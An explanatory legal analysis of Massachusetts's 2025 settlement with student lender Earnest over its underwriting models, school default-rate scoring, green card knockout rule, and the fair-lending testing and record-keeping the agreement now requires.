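# The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2025 settlement with Earnest Operations over AI lending models

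## What did Massachusetts and Earnest settle, and under which laws?

On 10 July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations LLC, a company that makes and refinances private student loans. In the press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), her office alleged that Earnest had broken consumer protection and fair lending laws, partly through artificial intelligence models that could lead to disparate harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The parties settled without a court weighing the evidence, and the terms are in a 22-page agreement, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. In paragraph 7, Earnest denies the allegations and denies breaking any state or federal law, and says it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

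The state alleged that Earnest let human underwriters override its models without written rules, scored refinancing applicants partly on the loan default rate of their school, and automatically rejected non-citizens without a green card. It also alleged that Earnest sent rejected applicants inaccurate or unspecific reasons and failed to test its models and staff decisions for unequal effects on protected groups. The investigation also covered targeted advertising, according to paragraph 4, but none of these allegations is about discrimination in choosing whom to advertise to.

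Earnest is a Delaware company formed in 2013. It launched personal loans in 2014, student loan refinancing in 2015 and new student loans in 2019, and it stopped offering personal loans in 2020. Refinancing replaces a borrower's existing student loans with a new one on different terms, so these applicants have already attended a school that a lender can evaluate.

The agreement never names Earnest's owner, which is the student loan company Navient. In a letter to nine US senators six weeks after the settlement, Sheldon (2025), Navient's general counsel, called Earnest a wholly owned subsidiary. The letter also gives an idea of scale: in 2024 Navient as a whole made 15,475 refinancing loans, at an average of $67,657 per borrower, and 15,193 loans to students still in school, at an average of $27,639. The $2.5 million is roughly what 37 of those refinancing customers borrowed. (The loan figures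 are national, and neither the letter nor the settlement breaks out Massachusetts.)

On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Navient reported that it had transferred in-school lending from Earnest to itself on 1 January 2026, though Earnest remains the group's refinancing brand. Paragraph 99 of the settlement binds Earnest's successors and anyone who controls its business in Massachusetts. Moving business within the group should therefore not end the settlement's duties, but the wording leaves some room to argue about whether they cover loans that Navient now makes itself.

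### A promise in place of a lawsuit

Massachusetts brought the case under Chapter 93A, the state's Consumer Protection Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts in trade. When the Attorney General believes a company has broken this law, she can sue under section 4. Under section 5, the Massachusetts General Court's *Assurance of discontinuance of unlawful method or practice*, she may instead accept an assurance of discontinuance, which is a written promise to stop the practice, and file it with the Superior Court in Suffolk County.

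In paragraph 6, Campbell accepts the assurance "in lieu of litigation" and acknowledges Earnest's cooperation with the investigation. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) incorrectly reports that the Attorney General sued Earnest. The mistake is easy to make, since section 5 requires the assurance to be filed in court, and so it carries the Superior Court's name and a "Civil Action" heading.

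Earnest had 30 days from the filing to pay the $2.5 million. Paragraph 65 of the agreement gives the Attorney General sole discretion to allocate it to payments to consumers, the state's General Fund, a fund for local consumer aid, or other programs that protect the public. Earnest has no say under paragraph 66. Some of the money may reach rejected applicants, but the agreement does not guarantee that or divide the sum into penalty, costs and restitution.

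In return, Earnest gets a fairly narrow release. Under paragraph 91, the Attorney General gives up her civil claims over the alleged conduct up to the filing date. The release binds nobody else, so rejected applicants, other states and federal agencies keep whatever claims they had. Paragraph 92 leaves her free to pursue anything Earnest does later, and paragraph 104 bars Earnest from presenting the settlement as official approval of its practices.

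If Earnest violates the assurance, the Attorney General must first notify the company, give it ten days to respond, and meet with it within two weeks of the notice. After that she can go to the Suffolk court, which keeps jurisdiction over the assurance. Under Section 5, in any later case she brings, evidence that Earnest violated the assurance is prima facie evidence that it violated Chapter 93A, which means it suffices unless Earnest rebuts it. The state could therefore start by showing that Earnest promised to test its lending models and didn't, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit it would have to persuade a judge that failing to test a lending model is unfair.

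Private plaintiffs get no such help. Section 10 of the same chapter, Massachusetts General Laws' *Notice to attorney general; injunction, prima facie evidence* (2018), makes a permanent injunction or court order that the Attorney General wins under section 4 prima facie evidence in a consumer's own suit. An assurance under section 5 is neither, so a borrower suing Earnest over the same facts would have to prove the whole case. This is probably one of the more valuable benefits to a company of settling early.

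Section 5 allows the Attorney General to reopen a closed matter at any time in the public interest, but paragraph 91 of the agreement releases Earnest "fully and finally". The agreement does not address this conflict, though the release would presumably give Earnest a strong defense if a later Attorney General tried to revive the old claims.

### Federal credit discrimination law in July 2025

Much of the state's case draws on the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed it in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and widened it in 1976. Since then, it has barred lenders from discriminating in any aspect of a credit transaction because of an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, or good-faith use of rights under federal consumer credit law. The act does not list immigration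 status, which complicates the state's objection to the green card rule.

Regulation B sets out the detailed rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for consumer lending rules, has maintained it since 2011. The version in force when Earnest settled dated from August 2024, according to the agency's overview page, *12 CFR Part 1002*.

Apart from the rare case of a lender openly stating a preference, there were two ways to prove discrimination under these rules. The CFPB's *ECOA Baseline Review* (2019), a manual for the agency's examiners, defines both. The first is disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. The official commentary to Regulation B (CFPB, 2014) gives the example of a lender that relaxes its credit standards for a white applicant but not for a similarly placed minority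 applicant. Proving disparate treatment doesn't require showing prejudice or a conscious intent to discriminate.

Disparate impact concerns a rule that the lender applies to everyone alike but that falls harder on a protected group. Intent is irrelevant here too. The commentary called this the "effects test" and illustrated it with a lender that demands a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit. The analysis has three steps:

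1. Does the rule produce a disparity? A minimum income could mean that the lender rejects women and minority applicants at a higher rate than men and non-minority applicants.
2. Does the rule meet a legitimate business need? If income demonstrably tracks creditworthiness for that amount of credit, the commentary's answer was that the standard would likely be permissible.
3. Could the lender meet the same need as well by less unequal means? If, say, a lower income threshold predicted repayment just as well, the lender could still be liable for keeping the higher one.

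A disparity alone therefore never made a lender liable. The lender could defend a variable that hurt Black applicants by showing that it predicted default and that nothing less harmful predicted it equally well.

The effects test had a weaker legal basis than its long use might suggest. ECOA's text does not mention effects. Regulation B based the test on the committee reports behind the 1976 amendments, in which Congress pointed to employment discrimination cases as a guide, and its commentary stated only that the Act "may" prohibit a practice with a discriminatory effect. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed the test nine months after the Earnest settlement, stressed that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate impact claims in employment and housing but had never ruled on them under ECOA. But the test was still in the regulation in July 2025,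 so Massachusetts could plead it.

### How Chapter 93A brings the federal law in

Chapter 93A gave the state two ways to challenge the same conduct. The state could argue that Earnest broke ECOA and that breaking a federal consumer law is itself an unfair or deceptive act, or it could argue that the conduct was unfair whether or not it broke ECOA.

For three of the five groups of allegations, the state alleged both an ECOA violation and a separate violation of Chapter 93A. Paragraph 42 alleges that each use of the school default rate violated ECOA "and thereby" Chapter 93A. Paragraph 43 alleges that the same practice was discriminatory, unfair and deceptive under Chapter 93A, without mentioning ECOA. The paragraphs on the green card rule and the rejection notices follow the same pattern. If a court had dismissed the ECOA claim, the state would still have had the separate Chapter 93A claim.

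The allegations about underwriters' discretion and the missing tests rest on Chapter 93A alone. This is arguably the most ambitious part of the case, because the state cites no statute or regulation that requires lenders to test their models for disparate impact. It contends that lending with untested models is unfair in itself, whether or not anyone proves that a particular model discriminated.

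Campbell had set out much of this reasoning fifteen months earlier, when she issued guidance on 16 April 2024 on how existing state law applies to AI (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office press release, 2024). Orrick's *Massachusetts Attorney General Shares Artificial Intelligence Guidance* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, described it as the first guidance of its kind from a state attorney general. The *Attorney General Advisory* creates no new duties. In it, Campbell argues that Chapter 93A is flexible by design, that the law still applies to AI systems that are new or opaque, and that using AI in breach of a federal consumer statute may also breach Chapter 93A. She also warns that creditors must give rejected applicants accurate and specific reasons even when a model made the decision.

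She also pointed to Chapter 151B, the state's anti-discrimination law, which covers practices that seem neutral but discriminate in practice. The Earnest agreement contains no Chapter 151B claim, so it doesn't show how that law would apply to a lender's model.

According to the state, Earnest stopped using the school default rate in September 2017 and dropped the green card rule at the end of June 2023. Both changes came before the advisory, so it could hardly have warned Earnest, at least about its scoring and eligibility rules. The state's theory must be that the law already covered this conduct at the time, which is also the advisory's main point.

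### One application, three stages

Paragraphs 25 to 27 describe Earnest's process only in general terms, and the company used different models at different times. This example follows an imaginary graduate who wants to refinance student loans in early 2017, when Earnest was using most of the disputed practices at once.

In the first stage, which Earnest called "prescreen decline", the company applied knockout rules, which are fixed criteria for declining an applicant automatically. Earnest declined applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders before they had submitted a full application and before anyone had looked at their ability to repay.

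A graduate who passed the earlier screening reached a stage called "quick decline", which applied more knockout rules. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office does not list the other thresholds, so it is impossible to tell who or how many people they excluded.

The refinancing model used features of the application to calculate a "risk score", which determined its recommendation on whether to lend and at what interest rate. A higher score meant a better rate. The score included a subscore for the cohort default rate of the applicant's school, a US Department of Education figure for how often a school's borrowers default on their loans.

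Earnest's policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any departure from the model's recommendation. But the state alleges that until 2018, ordinary underwriters could in practice override the model on both approval and price. For example, a graduate with a job at a top law firm could get a discount that the score alone did not justify. The state also alleges that some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different outcomes.

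A graduate whom Earnest turned down was entitled to an adverse action notice giving the specific reasons. When an employee made the decision, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. The state alleges that the menu lacked some of the real reasons, including certain educational variables, and that employees who could not find the right reason picked another.

### What the settlement counts as AI

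Little of this sounds like artificial intelligence in the current sense, and the refinancing model wasn't. Paragraph 10 defines an "Artificial Intelligence Model" as "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses to automate its underwriting decisions, which under paragraph 11 cover both approving and pricing loans. The definition includes machine learning but doesn't require it. Its language on machine learning closely follows a 2023 federal executive order on AI, whose wording Campbell had also used in her advisory, but the definition's opening words are much broader.

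The agreement's definitions cover even a table of points drawn up by hand. Paragraph 36 describes Earnest's original refinancing model as a "scorecard" for which people chose the variables and weights they hypothesized would predict default. No algorithm had to learn from data, but once software applied the table to applications automatically, it met the definition as fully as a neural network would. The model for new student loans may have been closer to what most people mean by AI, since the state alleges that Earnest designed it at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. The agreement does not identify the technique Earnest used.

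The breadth matters because most of Earnest's new duties to test and document its lending apply to these models, so the company cannot avoid them by replacing a machine learning system with a simpler formula. Headlines about "AI lending bias" can also mislead, because the agreement alleges an actual racial disparity from one variable, the cohort default rate, which was part of the hand-built scorecard.

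## Why did the state object to the school default rate and the green card rule?

The US Department of Education calculates a cohort default rate for each school in the federal student loan programs. The rate is the percentage of borrowers starting to repay federal loans in a set period who default before that period ends. The department uses it to cut off the schools with the highest rates from federal loans. According to *Private Student Loans* (2012), by the CFPB and the US Department of Education, a school lost its eligibility if its three latest rates were all above 25% or its latest was above 40%. Only five schools failed that test on the rates published in 2011.

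Private lenders have used a school's default rate for a different purpose, to help estimate an applicant's own chance of defaulting when they know little about the applicant. Earnest did this with refinancing applicants until 13 September 2017, when it removed the rate from its scorecard.

### How the school changed the score

The state does not disclose how many points the default-rate subscore was worth, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose two graduates have equally good finances, each has 70 points before their school is counted, and Earnest requires 75 for approval. The one whose school has a low default rate gets 10 more points and is approved with 80. The one whose school has a high default rate gets 2 more and is declined with 72.

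With these numbers, the school changes the decision only for applicants who have between 65 and 72 points from everything else. Applicants below that range fail and those above it pass whichever school they attended, though an approved graduate of the high-default school could still pay a higher interest rate.

Race appears nowhere in this calculation. The disparity comes from where people study. The CFPB and US Department of Education matched schools' default rates with their enrollment in the 2008–09 academic year:

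| Students | At schools with a rate under 5% | 5% to under 10% | 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 49.4% | 25.1% | 25.6% |
| Black | 31.0% | 28.1% | 40.9% |
| Hispanic | 35.4% | 27.5% | 37.2% |
| Asian | 65.7% | 19.2% | 15.1% |

The invented scorecard could give 2 points to every school with a default rate of 10% or more, and 10 points to the rest. If all applicants have 70 points from everything else and attend schools in these proportions, the lender declines about 26% of white applicants, 37% of Hispanic applicants and 41% of Black applicants. Earnest's real applicants were not a cross-section of all American students, so the real gap could have been much smaller than this, or larger.

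In paragraph 41, the state alleges that the subscore produced a disparate impact on both approvals and loan terms, with Black and Hispanic applicants "more likely to be penalized" than white applicants. The mechanism is easy to follow, but nobody outside the investigation can check the size of the effect, because the state publishes no approval rates, price differences or number of people affected. It also doesn't explain how it identified applicants' race or ethnicity. Federal law generally prohibits lenders from recording race outside the mortgage market, so regulators often estimate it from an applicant's address, which the two agencies thought unreliable for students who apply from a dormitory.

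### Warnings that came before Earnest's scorecard

When Earnest launched refinancing in 2015, lenders' use of educational data had already been controversial for years. In 2007, New York's attorney general had called it "educational redlining", a reference to the old practice of refusing credit to whole neighborhoods. Senator Warren's office recounts this in *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, a review of six companies' answers to questions from a group of senators in 2020.

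In 2008 Congress told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its audit agency, to find out whether lenders' use of school-level factors affected loan prices by race. Many of the lenders interviewed for GAO's *Higher Education* (2009) said the cohort default rate was the most commonly used of these factors. But GAO couldn't answer Congress's question because none of the major lenders would share their underwriting criteria or loan data, which they considered proprietary.

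In 2012, the CFPB and US Department of Education examined loan records from nine major lenders and found that most used the default rate to exclude whole schools. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many set the cutoff at 10% to 12%. Afterwards, most lowered it to between 6% and 8%, far below the levels at which the department itself would act. A few used the rate in custom scorecards that determined both approval and price, much as Earnest later did.

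The agencies found that Black and Hispanic students were almost twice as likely as students generally to attend schools above the 8% line rather than below it. At private four-year colleges, Hispanic students were more than seven times as likely. The agencies warned that lenders' use of the rate might reduce minority students' access to credit and raise the price they paid, and that lenders would need evidence of a legitimate business need. They acknowledged that they could not draw firm conclusions because the loan records did not include applicants' race or rejected applications.

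Enforcement followed in May 2014, when the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many American banks, settled with Sallie Mae Bank, a large student lender. The FDIC's *Consent Order, Order for Restitution, and Order to Pay Civil Money Penalty* mostly concerns late fees and the treatment of military borrowers, but paragraph 33 records the FDIC's finding that some of the bank's models for pricing student loans violated ECOA. The bank had removed the cohort default rate from those models at the FDIC's request, and the order prohibited it from using the rate again in pricing or underwriting.

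The order is a weak precedent. The bank neither admitted nor denied the charges, and the FDIC did not publish its analysis or say whether it had found disparate impact. The order's restitution plans covered only the other violations, so they paid borrowers nothing for the scoring models.

Even so, these documents support one part of Massachusetts's case, the allegation in paragraph 44 that Earnest "knew or should have known" that using the rate was unfair or deceptive. A new student lender choosing variables for a scorecard in 2015 could have found a federal report describing the problem and a federal order banning a major competitor from using the same variable, so Earnest would struggle to argue that the objection was unforeseeable.

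### Does the school predict anything useful?

Lenders have a serious argument for considering which school a borrower attends. A mortgage lender can look at income, credit history and the value of the house, but a full-time student may have little income, almost no credit history and nothing to repossess. The lender also usually pays out the whole student loan at the start, so it can't reduce a credit line later if the borrower's finances worsen. The CFPB and US Department of Education accepted that repayment might reasonably depend on how well a school prepares its students for work. They also noted that the government published no earnings data by program at the time, which left lenders with cruder substitutes like the default rate.

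The main reply is that an applicant who has never missed a payment loses points because other people who went to the same college defaulted. Senator Warren's office makes this objection to all "non-individualized" data. The objection isn't decisive by itself, since every statistical model, including a credit score, predicts one person's behavior from that of other people. But a credit score starts from the applicant's own record of borrowing and repaying, which the applicant can improve, while a graduate can't change their old school's default rate.

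The best-known dispute over lenders' use of school data concerns Upstart, an online lending platform whose model groups schools by their students' average admission test scores and does not use the default rate. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a test using hypothetical borrowers who had attended different schools. It found that Upstart would charge a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black university, $3,499 more over a five-year loan than a similar graduate of New York University.

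Upstart called the study inaccurate and misleading. In its letter to the senators, it said its model used more than 1,500 variables. It also compared the model with a traditional one it had built to CFPB specifications. On 2019 data, Upstart's model approved 46% more Black applicants and 46% more white applicants than the traditional model, and their average interest rates were 25% and 26% lower, respectively. Upstart also reported that Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted at similar or slightly higher rates than other borrowers with the same predicted risk. If the model had been overestimating their risk, they should have defaulted less often.

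Senator Warren's office objected that Upstart should have compared Black and Hispanic applicants with similar white applicants under the same model. This seems right about the approval figures, because if approvals rise by 46% for both groups, the ratio between them doesn't change. Upstart's default figures are a better defense because they address whether the model treats people according to their actual risk, but they don't show that the model needed the school variable to do so. According to the senators' staff, Upstart never disputed that the Howard graduate would pay more.

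Upstart also argued to its critics that credit scores correlate with race more strongly than school test scores do. It estimated that Black applicants made up 18% of those from schools in the lowest test-score group and 11% of those from schools in the highest. For credit scores, the range was much wider, from 25% in the lowest band to 8% in the highest. If a correlation with race were enough to rule out a variable, lenders would have to drop credit scores first. The three-step impact test doesn't rule out a variable for correlation alone, because a disparity is only its first step.

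Earnest would probably have struggled with the other two, business need and less harmful alternatives. The thin-credit-file argument is strongest for an 18-year-old starting college, but Earnest used the default rate in refinancing, where applicants had typically finished a degree, found work and begun repaying their loans. Earnest could check all of that directly. The state also said the scorecard rested on hypotheses about default, and Earnest would have needed data to show that the one about school default rates was correct.

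Alternatives to the school default rate were also available. College Ave, which lends to students still in school, told the senators that it used no school-level data. MeasureOne, which supplies academic data to lenders, offered a score based on a student's grades, credits and type of degree, and left out the school and major because these "could create a disparate impact". Earnest had dropped the school from its main refinancing model by the time it wrote to the senators in 2020, and continued to lend. None of this proves that a model without the default rate predicts equally well, but it would have given the state a good start on the third step.

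### A refusal before any assessment

The green card rule, which Earnest used until 30 June 2023, was much simpler. An engineer on a work visa with a high salary and a perfect payment record would have got the same automatic refusal as someone with no income. In paragraph 47, the state alleges that Earnest declined Massachusetts applicants for refinancing, new student loans and personal loans on this ground, but does not say how many.

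Because ECOA doesn't list immigration status, the state had to argue through national origin. The two clearly overlap. A rule against people without a green card falls almost entirely on people born abroad, and it may fall harder on some nationalities than others. The Supreme Court took a similar view of employment law in *Espinoza v. Farah* in 1973: an employer may not discriminate by citizenship when the purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. (The worker who brought that case lost, however, so the overlap alone was not enough.)

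The state alleges that the default rate "resulted in" a disparate impact, but it more cautiously alleges that the green card rule "created a risk of a disparate outcome" by national origin. It doesn't compare nationalities or allege that Earnest was trying to exclude any of them.

Regulation B also gave Earnest a defense for the green card rule that it lacked for the default rate. Under section 1002.6(b)(7), a lender may consider whether an applicant is a permanent resident (a green card holder), along with any other information it needs to determine its "rights and remedies regarding repayment". Immigration status can matter to repayment because Earnest's refinancing loans could run for as long as 20 years, and a borrower whose visa expires after three years may leave the country, making the debt harder to collect.

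The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* bars lenders from refusing someone for coming from a particular country but lets them consider immigration status. Another passage, which a user of the bankers' forum BankersOnline quotes, allows lenders to distinguish between a long-term permanent resident and someone in the country temporarily on a student visa. It adds that refusing a non-citizen is "not per se" discrimination by national origin.

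These passages permit a lender to consider immigration status. Within three years, federal agencies have leaned in opposite directions on whether a lender may consider that status alone.

### The federal statement of 2023 and its withdrawal

In October 2023, the CFPB and the Department of Justice (DOJ) issued the *Joint Statement on Fair Lending and Credit Opportunities for Noncitizen Borrowers*. In one of its examples, which closely resembles Earnest's green card rule, a lender with a blanket policy of refusing certain groups of noncitizens, whatever their individual qualifications, "may risk violating" ECOA. The agencies reasoned that some people in those groups would have credit scores or other circumstances that resolved any concern about repayment. They said a lender that claimed to need the blanket policy should have evidence for that.

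The statement was not binding, and it came more than three months after Earnest had dropped its rule. It was useful to Massachusetts mainly as support for a reading of the law that the state wanted to apply to earlier conduct. Bankers disputed that reading. ICBA's *CFPB DOJ law protects credit applicants regardless of immigration status* (2023), a notice from a trade group for community banks, objected that the statement appeared to contradict decades of practice and the guidelines of federal lending programs that require citizenship or permanent residency.

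On 12 January 2026, six months after the Earnest settlement, the CFPB and DOJ revoked their statement. Their *Withdrawal of Joint Statement on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (2026) argued that it had given the false impression that ECOA limits how lenders may consider immigration status. It added that immigration status can involve risks that an ordinary review of an applicant's finances will miss, such as a lack of work authorization. The agencies also did not accept that blanket policies were presumptively discriminatory.

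The withdrawal didn't change the law that applied to Earnest. The agencies noted that the 2023 statement had never been binding and that consumers' rights under ECOA had not changed. They also quoted Regulation B's condition that a lender may not use information to discriminate on a prohibited basis, which leaves some room for the state's theory. But a state making that argument today would be at odds with the federal agencies. According to PolicyRisk's *Lenders Told to Weigh Immigration Status for Loans*, an online summary, the CFPB went further in June 2026 and told mortgage and credit card lenders that they must sometimes consider immigration status when judging whether a borrower can repay.

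Section 1981, another federal civil rights law, applies to the green card rule more directly than ECOA does. It gives "all persons" the same right to make contracts as white citizens, and several federal appeals courts have read it to prohibit discrimination against people because they are not citizens. Under that reading, a plaintiff doesn't need to argue that the rule discriminates by national origin. The CFPB and DOJ cited a 2021 ruling in which a federal court in California allowed a Section 1981 case against SoFi, another student loan refinancer, to proceed. The court also said that Regulation B does not entitle a lender to refuse credit because of immigration status alone. Massachusetts did not cite Section 1981 against Earnest, but the settlement doesn't affect private claims, so a rejected applicant could still try suing under it if the time limit hasn't passed.

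### Which allegation is stronger?

The allegation about the default rate is stronger than the one about the green card rule, at least under the law as it stood in July 2025. Race is a protected ground, the state alleges an actual disparity, and federal agencies had warned lenders about this variable. Nothing in Regulation B specifically allowed Earnest to use it, and the company had better information about each refinancing applicant.

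The state's claim about the school default rate has two weaknesses. Outsiders have to take the disparity on trust because they don't have the underlying figures. Earnest had also stopped using the rate almost eight years before it settled, so it might have argued in court that the claim came too late. The assurance does not mention any agreement to extend the time limits for suing.

The facts of the green card rule would have been far easier to prove. The rule was explicit, it applied to everyone without a green card, and Earnest had used it until two years before the settlement. Linking immigration status to national origin is harder, because the state alleged only a risk and a regulation expressly lets lenders consider immigration status. The state's better argument was probably its Chapter 93A claim that rejecting people without considering whether they can repay is unfair. That claim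 doesn't depend on national origin, but no court has ruled on it in this case.

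## What must Earnest now do to govern and test its lending?

According to the state, Earnest had stopped using both the school default rate and the automatic green card rule before it settled. Most of its new duties concern how it checks its models and staff, and they respond to allegations about what it failed to do.

### Untested models

In paragraph 58, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact, either as a whole or variable by variable. It also alleges that people picked the variables for the refinancing model without firm procedures for deciding whether each one predicted default. Earnest allegedly built its model for new student loans to copy those refinancing decisions, so any bias in them could carry over to the new loans.

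Earnest's policy required someone to certify to the compliance officer that each new underwriting criterion complied with the company's fair lending policy, but according to paragraph 60, the compliance officer never received a written certification.

The state adds in paragraph 61 that Earnest advertised its underwriting technology, and that consumers reasonably expected the company to have adequate fair lending policies for it. This looks like the weakest part of the claim, because the state quotes no advertisement that mentioned testing.

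If the allegation is true, Earnest wasn't alone. The lender Climb Credit told senators in 2020 that it had done no such testing and thought it unwarranted, according to letters collected by Senator Warren's office. But Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the first of the civil rights law firm's four reports on Upstart's model, found that many lenders had well-established testing systems, though federal agencies had never prescribed an exact method. The state could therefore argue that testing was a normal precaution, and Earnest could reply that nobody had told lenders what testing was sufficient.

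Under paragraphs 67 to 76 of the settlement, Earnest must create an oversight team with a chairperson who is responsible for testing and records. Anyone at the company must be able to report concerns about algorithmic bias to the team without repercussions. Earnest must also test its underwriting models and knockout rules every year and define "trigger events" that require an extra test. The settlement's examples include a new or updated model, a credible employee complaint and a change in regulatory guidance.

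Earnest must also keep an inventory of its models, with the algorithm and data behind each one, its parameters, the dates of use and the test results. It must keep a similar inventory of its knockout rules, listing every threshold, and name a steward for that inventory. For each application, the company must keep a record of the inputs, the model's prediction, how Earnest used that prediction, the decision, any price offered and, if the applicant took the loan, the repayment history.

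These records could be more useful than the tests. Earnest could use them to rerun an old application without a disputed variable and see whether the decision changes. It could also check whether a model overestimates the default risk of one group, but only among borrowers, because rejected applicants have no repayment history with Earnest.

Paragraph 68 requires the program to reflect "applicable guidance and best practices" for AI but does not name any. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, describes the program's main elements as common features of effective AI governance. A large lender that already manages its models well would probably recognize most of them.

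### Unrecorded decisions by staff

The state alleges that the underwriters who could override Earnest's models until 2018 had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written policy on how to balance them. Earnest also had no practice of recording exceptions to a model's recommendation. According to paragraphs 29 and 33, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments. One adjustment could change whether an application was approved.

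The missing records are themselves a serious problem. Suppose underwriters approved 10% of the white applicants a model had rejected but only 5% of the Black applicants it had rejected. Nobody could find this pattern later unless the company had recorded both the model's recommendation and the override.

Under paragraph 77, Earnest must train underwriters in fair lending law, review their decisions and policies every year, and put controls on overrides. It must document every judgmental decision and keep the documents for at least four years. These duties apply only to the extent that Earnest still uses judgmental underwriting. In its March 2020 letter to the senators, Earnest described its decisions as highly automated, with people mainly verifying inputs and doing quality control. If that is still true, paragraph 77 may affect few applications.

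The same letter conflicts with one of the state's allegations. Earnest told the senators that its compliance team used "transactional testing" to look for discrimination in underwriting, including in judgmental credit decisions. This usually means checking individual loan files. In paragraph 58(d), the state alleges that Earnest failed to conduct any transactional testing of its judgmental underwriting. The settlement doesn't resolve the conflict. The state gives no dates for this failure, so it may have meant the years before 2018, when underwriters had the most discretion. The two sides may also have meant different things by testing, or one of them may have been wrong.

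Paragraph 77 does not expressly require transactional testing either. Earnest must "assess and monitor" staff decisions, but the paragraph does not specify how. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, another law firm's advice to lenders, recommends matched-pairs testing, in which a lender checks whether two applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. This would directly address the state's allegation that similar applicants sometimes did. The firm also recommends requiring senior officers to approve discretionary decisions, but Earnest's policy of this kind allegedly made no difference in practice.

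### Inaccurate reasons for rejection

The state alleges in paragraph 52 that some educational variables missing from Earnest's drop-down menu for adverse action notices could lower an applicant's score enough to cause a rejection.

Suppose an applicant falls three points short of approval after losing eight points for their school's default rate. If the menu has no entry for the school, an employee might select insufficient income. The applicant could then spend a year trying to earn more, even though the main obstacle was their school, which they could not change.

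Earnest later used a model to generate reasons for rejecting applicants, but the state alleges that this model sometimes failed to produce a specific reason. An employee then had to explain the rejection without knowing why the lending model had rejected the applicant.

Paragraph 78 requires Earnest to have methods for confirming that its system for generating reasons is accurate and for validating each reason on every notice. Earnest must also have methods to ensure that it uses "interpretable models" in underwriting. The settlement does not define this term, which usually means that people can trace a model's decision to particular inputs. A points scorecard qualifies. It is less clear whether a complex machine learning model would qualify if separate software estimated the reasons afterwards. On a strict reading, this requirement could be the settlement's tightest limit on the kind of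 AI that Earnest may use.

### What Earnest may no longer use

Paragraphs 79 to 82 contain four outright bans:

- Earnest may not use a school's cohort default rate as an input to any current or future model or process.
- The same ban covers a school's rank.
- Earnest may not automatically reject all non-citizens without a green card before underwriting, or use a model that replicates this rule.
- Earnest may not ask consumers for access to a social media account as a step in applying for a loan.

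Two of these go beyond the alleged harms. The state mentions school rank only as an example of an educational variable in Earnest's models and never alleges that it caused a racial disparity. The allegations don't mention social media.

The settlement also leaves Earnest free to use some related variables. Earnest may still consider immigration status during full underwriting, though a model that gave it enough weight to reject everyone without a green card would presumably replicate the old rule. The settlement doesn't ban degree type or other facts about a school, such as its graduates' average earnings. Earnest told the senators in 2020 that its main refinancing model sorted degrees into 16 types and weighted them by their historical unemployment rates. Earnest would have to use its annual tests to check whether any of these variables causes a similar problem.

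### What Earnest's own figures can show

The settlement contains no test results, but some approval rates that Earnest gave the senators in 2020 can illustrate a basic test. Testing usually starts with the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal.

The figures cover Earnest's main refinancing loan and NaviRefi, a separate product it designed for Navient's existing customers. Those for the main loan run from April 2019 through January 2020, and those for NaviRefi run from January 2019 through January 2020.

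| Product and type of school | Approval rate | Rate for applicants from other schools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main loan, schools with many minority students | 64.2% | 73.5% | 0.87 |
| Main loan, community colleges | 48.0% | 73.9% | 0.65 |
| NaviRefi, schools with many minority students | 64.4% | 68.1% | 0.95 |
| NaviRefi, community colleges | 62.1% | 68.3% | 0.91 |

Whether 0.87 is a problem depends on the threshold. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. Relman Colfax used a stricter threshold of 0.90 in its Upstart work, partly because a lender can adjust an automated model and measure the effect more easily than most employers can with a hiring test. For schools with many minority students, Earnest's main loan would pass the 0.80 threshold but fail the 0.90 one.

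These figures compare schools, so they can't show whether Earnest discriminated by race. The first group includes white graduates of schools with many minority students, and the second includes Black graduates of mostly white schools. The overall approval rate for the main loan was 73.4%, which implies that only about 1% of applications came from schools with many minority students. So most of Earnest's Black and Hispanic applicants had probably attended other schools.

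The figures also come from well after September 2017, when Earnest removed the default rate from its refinancing scorecard, so they are not evidence of that variable's effect. Because they count only submitted applications, they probably leave out people whom the green card rule rejected before they could submit one. This is a good reason for the settlement to require separate tests of knockout rules.

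Chance could also explain some of the gap. Besides applying the 0.90 threshold, Relman Colfax required a disparity in approvals to exceed two standard deviations, a common test of statistical significance. Earnest did not disclose how many applications it received. If 1% came from schools with many minority students, the gap for the main loan would be about 1.5 standard deviations with 5,000 applications and almost 5 with 50,000.

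### Should a test control for income and credit?

Earnest attributed the gaps to applicants' incomes and credit profiles, including their credit scores. One way to check this is with statistical controls, which compare approval rates among applicants with similar incomes and credit scores. If the gaps disappear, those factors account for them statistically.

That would not necessarily clear the model. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with a credit score below 700, which excludes 30% of Black applicants and 15% of white applicants, and approves everyone else. The adverse impact ratio is 70% divided by 85%, or 0.82. The gap disappears after controlling for credit score, because people with the same score always get the same decision. But the cutoff caused the whole disparity, and a different cutoff or a better measure of risk might work as well with less disparity.

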